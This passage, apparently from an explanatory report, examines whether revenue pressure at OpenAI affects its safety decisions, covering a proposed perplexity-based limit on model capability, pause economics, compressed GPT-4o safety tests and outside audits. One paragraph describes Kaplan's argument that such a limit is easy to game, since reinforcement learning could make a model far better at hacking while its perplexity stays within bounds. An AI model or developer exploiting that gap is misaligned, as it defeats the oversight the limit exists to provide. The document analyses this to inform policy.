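On November 30, three days before the memo, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

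They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

**Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)**

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Its perplexity is 4 if it gave every piece a probability of one in four, and 2 if it gave every piece one in two. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a perplexity that no company's model could go below until the company had shown its safeguards.

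An agreement to pause together could greatly reduce the sales each company loses by putting safety first. Suppose OpenAI would lose $4 billion in sales to rivals by pausing alone for six months, but only $1 billion if everyone paused, because customers would have no better product to switch to. Directors who consider only the mission should be willing to pause in either case, but managers with a revenue target will resist the $4 billion pause far more. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework already reflected this pressure. It allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI disclosed the change publicly and did not add meaningfully to the overall risk.

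Brockman can therefore support both the limits and the revenue target without contradicting himself, because he would compete hard for sales within limits that bind every company. But until the other companies agree to those limits, only the revenue target is in force.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also disputed the choice of measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He thought a perplexity limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. A company could then make its model much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed above the limit. Kaplan still offered to work with OpenAI on the idea.

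The proposal is evidence of what Altman and Brockman say they would accept. It has not yet cost OpenAI any sales, so it can't show what they would do if it did.

### Has revenue changed a safety decision?

There is strong evidence that OpenAI is under pressure to raise revenue. It burns cash quickly, missed its internal sales target, had trouble raising money and has told its staff to think about revenue first. None of this proves that OpenAI has released a model too early or weakened a safeguard to make a sale.

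The best evidence that commercial pressure affects safety work at OpenAI predates the revenue target. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. One employee said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a new model now had days, which OpenAI attributed to more efficient methods. The first case also came before the safety committee existed, but both suggest that managers tend to set a launch date first and then fit the tests to it.

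Other signs are harder to interpret. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved in roughly two years. A company can dissolve a team and reassign its work, so it would be more useful to know how many people and chips OpenAI assigned to safety before and after the teams were dissolved.

The clearest proof that revenue changed a decision would be a dated record of a manager refusing a delay or safeguard that safety reviewers had requested, because of a sales forecast. For example, a manager might write in an email that a model must ship by March 31 to reach the quarter's target, although the reviewers wanted two more weeks. The record would also have to show that no new safety evidence had arrived between the request and the refusal, since managers sometimes have good technical reasons to overrule a reviewer.

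Without such a record, outsiders could compare launches. They might find that tests became shorter after December 3, that OpenAI granted more exceptions to its safety rules near the end of a quarter, or that it vetted large customers less strictly than small ones. They would need many launches to detect a change. If the committee normally delays one launch in ten, there is a 43% chance that it delays none of the next eight even if nothing has changed, so a year without delays would be weak evidence that the committee had become less strict.

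Some of this information could become public. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to include when and why the committee delayed models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The rules for their work cover conversations with employees and publication of the results. Christiano wants people to judge OpenAI by behavior they can verify from outside. In the months before the IPO, the most convincing behavior would be a long delay to a model that OpenAI needed to meet its sales forecast.
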